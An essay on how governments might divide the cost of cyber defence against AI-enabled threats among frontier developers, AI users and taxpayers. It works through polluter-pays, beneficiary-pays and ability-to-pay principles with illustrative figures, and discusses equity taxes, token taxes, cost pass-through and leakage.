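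Suppose investors value B at $500 billion. If B issues enough new shares to give the state 2% of the company, the state receives shares worth about $10 billion, and the existing owners' stake falls to 98%. The tax reaches foreign owners too. Bearer-Friend and Polcz give the example of a Saudi state fund with a stake in an American AI firm. The United States cannot tax the fund's wealth directly, but it can reduce the value of that stake. They argue that shareholders would bear most of the cost, and that shareholders in successful technology companies are the people most able to pay.

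They describe three forms the payment could take. A firm could issue shares in the same mix it already has, put its AI business into a separate company and hand over part of that company, or create a new type of share whose voting and profit rights are set by law. They do not want the state to have a controlling stake, so firms would pay the tax only once.

Senator Bernie Sanders turned the idea into a much larger proposal in June 2026. According to its official summary, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would impose a tax of 50% of the equity of any company with at least $200 million a year in receipts from AI. A company would have to pay within 90 days and separate its AI business from the rest. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that the company would issue 100 new shares for every 100 existing ones to give the government half. The government would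 also receive half of any shares issued later, including those given to staff, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026).

Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would run the fund and cast its votes. Senator Bernie Sanders' office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would start with $7 trillion and pay out 5% a year, enough to give everyone in America more than $1,000. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, thought the bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress.

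Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested that leading AI companies give 5% of their equity to an American public fund, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (2026). Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, distrust voluntary arrangements. They expect private deals between companies and the president that would probably give the public no votes and that a later administration could undo.

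The main practical objection is that shares provide no money until somebody sells them or the company pays a dividend. Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, points out that AI companies do not usually pay dividends, so a government that needs revenue would have to sell shares and might eventually run out. If the state sold $1.5 billion of its $10 billion stake in B each year to pay for defence, the stake would last less than seven years unless its value rose. Sanders's fund would need $350 billion in its first year. In their original article, Bearer-Friend and Polcz wanted the fund to keep its shares and borrow against them. In a later essay on the bill, they suggested that a fund with half of a company could sell some shares regularly and still have a lot of influence.

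Ownership could also distort what the state does. Public directors under Sanders's bill would have to pursue goals such as worker welfare and public safety even against the company's financial interests. Reason's *Bernie Sanders proposes AI tax to give everyone $1,000 a month* (2026) objects that this would undermine the profits the fund depends on. American Action Forum worries that competing firms whose directors had the same instructions would stop competing properly. For defence costs, the opposite danger to the one Reason describes is probably more serious, because a state that pays citizens $1,000 each from AI shares has a reason to oppose any safety rule that would lower the share price.

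The tax would probably slow investment, as Bearer-Friend and Polcz accept, and owners would challenge it in court as a seizure of property. The best precedent they cite in support of the tax is a 1929 case in which the US Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. Shares in a large company are easier to value than most goods, but a court might still treat taking half a company differently from taking a few shells.

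Even if all these problems have solutions, a tax in shares would only give B a way to pay. It would not justify making AI firms pay when others do not. Sanders's bill would take half of small developer C and nothing from retailer E or the bank. Its supporters justify that mainly by saying that AI firms used the public's writing and data and will put people out of work, but neither reason concerns ability to pay. Avi-Yonah mentions an older proposal, by the economist Dean Baker, that fits the principle better. It would replace the whole corporate tax with public shareholdings, so that the state would own 21% of every corporation, the same percentage it now takes from profits.

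### One burden or all of them

The bill in the table leaves out everything people have to pay for other than defence. Caney calls this approach *isolationism* in *Distributive Justice and Climate Change*. An isolationist looks for a fair way to share one burden and ignores everything else that people pay or are owed. An *integrationist* takes other considerations into account. Caney defends a strong form of integrationism, in which a theory of justice applies to everything each person has and owes, and no single burden needs its own principle.

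Caney argues that it makes little sense to apply the ability to pay principle to one problem in isolation. Some people support the principle because a dollar matters less to the rich than to the poor, and others because it makes society more equal. Both reasons apply equally to roads, schools and pensions, so neither is a reason to apply the principle only to climate change or cyber defence.

Counting the tax that firms already pay can greatly change what each owes. Suppose A already pays $9 billion a year in tax on its $30 billion surplus, while E has arranged its affairs to pay only $2 billion on $20 billion. For simplicity, suppose also that they alone fund the $10 billion programme. If the programme is considered in isolation, A owes $6 billion and E owes $4 billion. But if each is to pay the same percentage of its surplus in total, including existing tax, both should pay 42%, which is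 $12.6 billion for A and $8.4 billion for E. A then owes another $3.6 billion and E another $6.4 billion.

One argument for isolationism comes from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who held that different goods should be distributed by different rules, such as medicine by need and university places by talent. Caney replies that climate burdens affect all these areas, because hospitals and universities both use energy. Defence costs do too, since hospitals, schools and power stations all need protection.

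A more practical defence of settling one problem at a time is that governments will never agree on a whole theory of justice. Caney answers that nobody can know whether this approach is worthwhile without weighing what it leaves out, and that combining issues sometimes makes agreement easier. Countries agreed to phase out ozone-depleting gases, for example, once the talks also covered money and substitutes. A separate AI levy might still be easier to pass than a reform of the whole tax system, because voters can see what it is for. Faivre and Cen point out that the US Senate can pass tax bills by a simple majority, but that applies as much to general taxes as to AI taxes.

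If the integrationists are right, the natural way to pay for defence is general taxation, which is how countries pay for police and armies. Governments add the police budget to their other spending and collect the total through taxes that usually take more from people with more money, without working out a separate fair share of the police budget for each rich company. Caney suggests progressive taxation in industrialised countries to pay for the Remainder.

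Suppose the state can tax $2 trillion a year in incomes and profits. A 0.5% tax would raise the $10 billion. Someone with $20,000 of taxable income would pay $100, and someone with $2 million would pay $10,000. A would pay $150 million, E $100 million and C $5 million. A's bill is about one-fortieth of the $5.88 billion in the table because everyone else who can afford to pay is also paying.

Actual tax systems are often less fair than this. Raising the money through a flat charge of $200 on each of 50 million taxpayers, for example, would take 1% of a $20,000 income but only 0.01% of a $2 million income. An unfair tax system is a reason to put the extra cost on those who now pay too little, who may or may not include AI companies.

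A government could also borrow the money, on the grounds that people will be richer later. Caney rejects a similar argument for leaving climate change to future generations, because waiting makes the damage more expensive and because people should not be wronged in the first place. Both are objections to delay, so they do not apply if the government buys the defences now and repays part of the cost from later taxes, though lenders would want interest.

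Governments sometimes charge particular groups for protection. Air passengers in the United States pay a fee towards airport security because they use it, and English football clubs pay for police inside their grounds because their matches make the policing necessary. These charges don't depend on wealth, so a poor club, rather than the rich bank next door, pays for policing at its matches. A government that wants much more than $150 million a year from A needs a similar reason, because A's wealth alone is not enough.

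## Combining the principles and choosing what to charge

Most climate ethicists combine the principles because each one, used alone, gives some results that are hard to accept. In the worked case, polluter-pays leaves $6 billion of the programme unfunded, beneficiary-pays charges firm B nothing for the threat its models create, and ability-to-pay treats an AI developer like any other company of the same wealth. Heyward describes three ways to combine principles. A government can apply them in order, give each a weight, or charge only those who meet two of them.

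### Polluters first, then those who can afford it

Caney applies the principles in order. Polluters pay for the harm they caused, and the wealthy pay for the Remainder. The worked case needs one addition, because D's $2 billion is not part of the Remainder but somebody still has to pay it. The steps are then:

1. A, B and C pay for their own shares of the threat, which come to $1.5 billion, $1.5 billion and $1 billion. This raises $4 billion.
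2. A, C and E pay the other $6 billion in proportion to their surpluses of $30 billion, $1 billion and $20 billion. A pays $3.53 billion, E pays $2.35 billion and C pays $0.12 billion.

The table compares the totals with the bills that each principle produces alone.

| Party | Polluter pays | Beneficiary pays | Ability to pay | In sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, frontier firm | $1.50bn | $6.45bn | $5.88bn | $5.03bn |
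| B, frontier firm | $1.50bn | nil | nil | $1.50bn |
| C, small domestic open-weight developer | $1.00bn | $0.32bn | $0.20bn | $1.12bn |
| D, foreign developer | $2.00bn, but out of reach | out of reach | out of reach | out of reach |
| E, retailer that only uses AI | nil | $3.23bn | $3.92bn | $2.35bn |
| Left unpaid | $6.00bn | nil | nil | nil |

Only the sequence charges both B and E. It also charges C more than its whole surplus, which is hard to defend. The state could avoid this by counting only the surplus each company has left after the first step. C would then owe $1 billion and E $2.47 billion, while A would still owe $5.03 billion.

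The next table shows how the bills change under different assumptions. In the third and fourth rows, the estimates for all four developers are wrong by half.

| Assumption | A | B | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $5.03bn | $1.50bn | $1.12bn | $2.35bn |
| C is exempt from both steps | $5.70bn | $1.50bn | nil | $2.80bn |
| Developers cause half as much | $5.46bn | $0.75bn | $0.66bn | $3.14bn |
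| Developers cause half as much again | $4.60bn | $2.25bn | $1.58bn | $1.57bn |
| B cannot pay | $5.91bn | nil | $1.15bn | $2.94bn |

A owes less when developers as a group cause more of the threat, because it pays 37.5% of the polluters' share in the first step but 59% of whatever remains for the second. Between the third and fourth rows, B's bill triples while A would pay about $5 billion in either case, so errors in measuring the threat matter much more to B.

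The sequence also treats screening more sensibly than polluter pays does, because it rewards A more for stopping attackers than for moving them elsewhere. Suppose A turns away attackers who add $1 billion to defence costs. If they give up, the programme costs $9 billion and A saves the full $1 billion. If they switch to D's models, A's own share drops by $1 billion but the second step grows by the same amount. A pays 59% of that increase, so it saves only $0.41 billion. Under pure polluter pays, A would save $1 billion either way. This incentive applies only to firms that pay in the second step. B does not, so it would have no more reason to stop attackers than to move them.

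A's $5.03 billion depends heavily on who else pays in the second step. If the state raised the $6 billion with a 0.3% tax on $2 trillion of incomes and profits, A would pay $90 million in that step and $1.59 billion in total, and E's bill would be $60 million.

The sequence leaves out beneficiary pays. Baatz would put it straight after polluter pays, so in the worked case those who gained from AI would cover D's $2 billion, and those with the largest surpluses would cover the $4 billion that has no AI cause. A would then owe $5.14 billion, B $1.50 billion, C $1.14 billion and E $2.21 billion. No bill changes by more than $140 million, which supports Heyward's suspicion that the principle may be redundant once the other two are in place. Heyward calls the choice "double or quits", meaning that beneficiaries should either owe alongside the polluters from the start or drop out of the scheme.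 The bills would change more if the second step included a rich bank that made no use of AI, because under Baatz's order the bank would owe nothing towards D's share.

### Weighting the principles

A government can also score each party on two principles and combine the scores. Page examines two climate proposals that do this. Oxfam's Adaptation Finance Index gives equal weight to how much each country emitted above a safe level and to its ability to pay. The United States had 51.4% of the responsibility and 36.0% of the ability, so equal weights would give it about 44% of the bill. The Greenhouse Development Rights framework, by the campaign group EcoEquity, weights ability at 60% and responsibility at 40%.

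Page objects that neither proposal explains its weights. Equal weights are convenient, but that doesn't justify them, and the 60/40 split has little more justification. The weights matter because a poor country that has polluted heavily will want a high weight on ability to pay, while a rich country with clean industries will want a low one.

In the worked case, adding the scores with a 60/40 split, with the 40% on responsibility, gives A $5.03 billion, B $1.50 billion, C $1.12 billion and E $2.35 billion. These are the same amounts as under the sequence, because the polluters within the state's reach cause 40% of the threat. A sequence is in effect a weighting whose weights come from the facts of the case, which answers Page's objection. With equal weights, B would owe $1.88 billion, which is $380 million more than the cost it causes, even though it has no surplus. Any weight on responsibility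 above 40% makes B pay for part of the threat that others cause.

Page's own proposal works in stages. Ability to pay determines who has to contribute, past benefits set each contributor's provisional share, and responsibility then adjusts the shares. In the worked case, this would exempt B at the first stage, however dangerous its models were. A, C and E would start with their beneficiary-pays bills, then A's and C's would rise and E's would fall. Page leaves the size of the adjustment open, so the proposal does not yet determine how much these three would pay.

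Both weighted proposals also use a threshold to protect the poor. The Greenhouse Development Rights framework exempts people with incomes of $9,000 a year or less, whichever country they live in, while Oxfam exempted every country that scored less than 0.9 on the United Nations' Human Development Index. Page shows how arbitrary Oxfam's cut-off can be. Portugal scored 0.904 in 2004 and 0.897 in 2005, so whether it owed a full share of the bill depended on which year's score Oxfam used. An AI levy that started at $500 million of revenue would have the same problem with a company whose revenue was $505 million one year and $495 million the next. Charging only for revenue above the threshold would avoid the sudden jump.

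### Requiring two grounds at once

A stricter approach is to charge only parties that meet two conditions, such as having caused some of the harm and being able to pay. These parties have the least reason to complain, because they can't object that they had nothing to do with the harm or that they can't afford the charge. Caney's first step partly follows this approach, because it excuses polluters whom the charge would push below a decent standard of living.

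Mintz-Woo points out in *Compensation Duties* that stricter conditions on who must pay may leave too few people to cover the burden. In the worked case, if D is out of reach, the only parties left that contributed to the threat and also made a surplus are A and C. If they pay just for what they caused, the state collects $2.5 billion and is $7.5 billion short. If they cover the full $10 billion in proportion to their surpluses, A owes $9.68 billion, although its own models cause 15% of the threat. A would then also be paying for the threat from B's models, D's models and ordinary burglars.

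Multiplying scores has a similar effect, because anything multiplied by zero is zero. According to Page, the Greenhouse Development Rights framework multiplies its two scores rather than adding them. If the state did this with the 60/40 weights, B and E would owe nothing and A would owe about $9 billion.

Requiring firms to meet two conditions is more useful for deciding who must follow a rule than for dividing a large cost. Anthropic's proposed testing duties take this approach, applying to companies that train very large models and also have large AI revenues or research budgets. A loss-making developer such as B would still be covered, because research spending counts as well as revenue.

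### Credit for helping defenders

Frontier firms already offer defenders some help, such as the resources that OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide for a British biosecurity lab. They may reasonably ask whether this help reduces what they owe. Most versions of the three principles ignore the good side effects of a harmful activity. The exception is "polluter pays, then receives", which Mintz-Woo and Leroux proposed for people who gain from a warmer climate.

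Mintz-Woo defends it by comparison with useful inventions. Someone who finds a much better way to teach a complicated medical procedure may make a lot of money, but the public also gains from having more experts. It could be sensible to pay the inventor extra for that public gain, because otherwise people have too little reason to invent such things. Mintz-Woo thinks that polluters should be treated similarly, and that "a big stick plus a small carrot" would persuade them better than a stick alone. Polluters must still pay for the harm first, and they then receive only windfalls that nobody else earned.

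Suppose A finds flaws in widely used software and reports them to the makers, who repair them. Some hospitals avoid $100 million of emergency work without doing anything new, so their saving is a windfall. Other hospitals use free access to A's models to build their own monitoring, which saves them $50 million. They earned that saving and should keep it. A could therefore claim up to $100 million, but only after paying the $1.5 billion it owes as a polluter.

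The order matters because the hospitals that gain may not be the ones that lose. If A subtracted the $100 million and paid $1.4 billion, some hospitals would go without compensation because others had happened to gain. Collecting A's reward from hospitals would be odd, though, since they are short of money and never asked for the threat. A state that wanted to encourage this kind of work could fund the reward from general taxes.

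Free access is harder to value than cash. If A gives away access with a list price of $200 million, and hospitals use half of it and would have paid only $60 million for that half, the gift is worth about $60 million to them. Providing it may cost A even less and may later bring in paying customers. A promise of "up to" some amount should earn no credit until the help arrives.

A cash contribution also needs clear terms. If A gives $100 million to the defence programme and the state then applies the sequence to the rest of the cost, the second step shrinks to $5.9 billion. A's bill falls by $59 million, E's by $39 million and C's by $2 million, so A has partly paid E's bill. If the state instead treats the $100 million as an advance payment, A's bill falls by the full amount. That is fairer to A, but the money is then part of what A owes rather than a gift. The state should also decide what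 counts as a contribution, since a firm that chooses for itself may fund an impressive laboratory while hospitals still can't afford network monitoring.

### Matching the charge to the principle

A tax authority cannot tax "responsibility" or "benefit" directly, so it needs a *tax base*, something it can measure and tax, such as sales or profit. Faivre and Cen's general rule is that a tax corrects behaviour better the closer its base is to the harmful activity, and redistributes gains or funds public services better the closer its base is to profits or revenue.

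Polluter pays therefore fits a charge on release or misuse. Faivre and Cen add that a charge meant to change behaviour should fall on something the firm can still reduce, which excludes models it has already published. They also recommend taxing close to the source when a harm is irreversible, citing the unrestricted availability of frontier models without safeguards as an example. A charge on misuse has a drawback, because they note that nobody can easily forecast which capabilities attackers will exploit.

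A release charge could be lower for models that do well on safety tests. Faivre and Cen discuss exemptions of this kind and warn that firms may learn to pass the tests without reducing the underlying risk much. If A could halve its $1.5 billion bill by having its model refuse 500 known test questions, it would probably train the model on those questions. The testers would have to keep their questions secret and change them often.

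A charge on revenue or on *tokens*, the words and fragments of words that a language model reads and writes, fits the beneficiary-pays principle. Developers already bill many customers by the token. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose adding a percentage tax to the bill at the point of sale. Only AI companies above a set revenue would pay. The tax is meant to replace wage-tax revenue that governments may lose to automation and to spread AI's gains between countries. The proposal does not concern cyber defence, but a government could spend the money on that.

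A token tax would reach some foreign developers, because the customer's country would collect it. If D sells access to its model over the internet, the state could tax those sales even though it can't tax D's profits. But the version that Irwin and colleagues favour applies only to final consumers. E, the largest beneficiary after A, buys AI to run its business, so its purchases would probably be exempt and it would pay nothing directly. A government that adopted the tax to charge beneficiaries would have to drop that exemption.

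Token counts are also a poor measure of gains. An engineer might use 10,000 tokens to save a factory $1 million, and a teenager might use the same number on jokes. Counting tokens is difficult too, because a developer can split the same text into tokens in several ways and hide the tokens a model uses while it reasons. Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud companies check the counts against their own records. If that failed, the developer would pay a standard rate based on average use, and auditors would inspect the model as a last resort. Irwin and colleagues admit that the first two methods still need research.

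The ability-to-pay principle supports a charge on profits, or on shares when a rich company makes no profit. Faivre and Cen think a tax on unusually high profits may suit the dangers of very large models, because it reaches the firms that gain most without anyone having to trace an attack. With a 20% tax on AI profits above $10 billion, A would pay $2 billion and B nothing. But a careful firm would pay as much as a careless one with the same profits, and equally profitable banks and retailers would be exempt.

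American politicians have not always said which principle they have in mind. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed an AI Horizon Fund, which Faivre and Cen describe as using contributions from technology firms to support workers, infrastructure and environmental mitigation. That list does not include defence costs, though protecting the electricity grid might count as infrastructure. A fund like this could base contributions on releases, revenue or profits, and A and B would pay very different amounts in each case.

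A government can also use more than one tax, as Faivre and Cen stress. Under the sequence, a release charge could raise the first $4 billion and a tax on all large companies' profits could raise the other $6 billion. If the aim was to repay hospitals, the law would have to reserve the revenue from the release charge for defence. California similarly reserves part of a tobacco tax increase that voters approved in 2016 for programmes to keep schoolchildren from smoking.

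### If firms pass the charge on

A company that pays a tax may pass the cost on to others. Suppose A sells $60 billion of AI services a year and the state collects its $1.5 billion as a 2.5% tax on those sales. If A raises its prices by 2% and keeps its customers, they pay $1.2 billion and A's shareholders lose $0.3 billion. E, which buys $1 billion of services from A, pays an extra $20 million. Hospitals that buy $500 million of services pay an extra $10 million, which adds to the costs the tax was supposed to cover.

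Whether it matters that customers bear most of the charge depends on the principle. Under the economic version of polluter pays, higher prices are part of the purpose because, as Faivre and Cen point out, they reduce demand for the harmful activity and encourage firms to look for less heavily taxed alternatives. Under the moral version, A owes a debt, and having its customers pay most of it largely defeats the purpose. Passing on the charge may satisfy beneficiary pays better, because E and other users gain from AI and would otherwise pay nothing. The conflict is greatest with ability to pay, since a student and a bank face the same price increase. Irwin and colleagues worry that higher prices could push out people who can only just afford AI.

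They leave open how much of a token tax customers would pay, and call for economists to model it. The answer depends partly on what is taxed. A token tax makes each sale more expensive to supply, so firms will normally raise prices. If A already charges the price that earns it the most, a tax that takes a fifth of its profit gives it no reason to change that price, because the same price still leaves it with the most profit. A fixed charge on a past release also gives A no reason to raise its price, because A owes the same amount however much it sells afterwards. In the longer run, investors may put less money into firms that face such charges, which could raise prices by reducing competition.

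So the charge that fits each principle also tends to fall on roughly the right party. A government that wants A itself to pay should use a fixed charge or a tax on profits, and one that wants users to pay should tax sales. The sales tax could exempt hospitals and other defenders, as long as companies cannot easily pass themselves off as defenders.

### If business moves to models that nobody charges

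A firm cannot raise its prices much if customers have an untaxed alternative, such as D's models. Customers may switch to those models, and so may attackers. Climate economists call this kind of movement *leakage* and measure it by dividing the rise in emissions abroad by the fall at home.

*Would border carbon adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion, 2014) combined the results of 25 studies. On average, the studies' economic models predicted that for every 100 tonnes a climate policy cut at home, emissions abroad would rise by 14 tonnes, or by 6 tonnes if importers also had to pay for the carbon in their goods. *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?* (Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan, 2019) examined trade under Europe's carbon market and found no evidence of leakage. But carbon prices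 were low for much of the period, and many factories received free permits to discourage them from leaving.

Leakage could be much worse for AI than for carbon emissions. A company can often switch models by changing some software, while moving a steelworks takes years. An attacker who moves from a screened model to an open one may also become more dangerous, whereas a tonne of carbon does the same damage wherever a factory emits it.

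Suppose a charge leads A to improve its safeguards, which removes $300 million of the threat. If 14% of that reappears through D's models, $42 million comes back. If attackers can also do three times as much damage with D's models, $126 million comes back, and the country is still $174 million better off. But if half of the $300 million moves to D's models and becomes three times as damaging, $450 million comes back, and the country is $150 million worse off. Faivre and Cen warn about leakage but do not estimate it, so nobody can yet say which case is closer to the truth.

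One remedy is to tax sales according to where the customer is, as the token tax does. This works like a charge on imported carbon, because A and D face the same tax on what they sell in the country. But the tax does not reach a company that downloads D's model and runs it on its own computers. Irwin and colleagues treat this as a central weakness of their proposal and suggest research on an international register of advanced chips and on ways to monitor how owners use them. Such a register and monitoring would require a lot of surveillance to collect a small tax, and would probably miss attackers anyway, since they can rent or steal computers.

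A fixed charge on past releases may be a better answer. A would owe the same amount whether its customers stayed or left, so it would have no reason to raise prices and drive them to D. But developers might expect more charges of this kind and move before their next release. Irwin and colleagues cite evidence that innovative firms tend to move to places with lower taxes, and Faivre and Cen note that firms can also shift data centres, intellectual property or reported profits. A frontier firm would still want to sell to customers in a large, rich country after moving, so the state could make payment a condition of selling there.

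Other governments may also object. The United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed the revenues of its large internet companies. Irwin and colleagues therefore suggest that groups of countries act together, as the European Union did with its privacy law. This would also reduce leakage, because firms would have fewer untaxed places to go.

Leakage is mainly an objection to the economic version of polluter pays, which aims to reduce the harm. On the moral version, A still owes a debt for past harm even though its customers might leave. But if the state collected that debt in a way that made hospitals less safe, it would fail the people A owes.

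### What the public thinks is fair

For *Citizens' perceptions of justice in international climate policy* (2016), Joachim Schleich and colleagues surveyed more than 3,300 people in China, Germany and the United States about how countries should share the cost of cutting emissions. People in all three countries ranked the principles in the same order, with responsibility for emissions first and ability to pay second, ahead of equal emissions per person and a rule based on countries' existing emissions. Caney's sequence also puts responsibility before ability to pay.

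People seem less principled when they can see what each rule would cost them. In *A Fair Share* (2013), Fredrik Carlsson and colleagues asked Americans and Chinese people to choose between rules for dividing the cost of cutting emissions. Both groups tended to favour rules that were cheaper for their own country.

These surveys are only a rough guide to opinion about AI firms. They were about countries, and the countries that have polluted most are often rich, so respondents rarely had to choose between the two principles. Researchers surveying opinion about AI would have to ask whether a developer that loses money should pay more than a profitable retailer that only uses AI. They should ask the question twice, the second time after telling respondents that the charge might add $5 a month to their own subscriptions.
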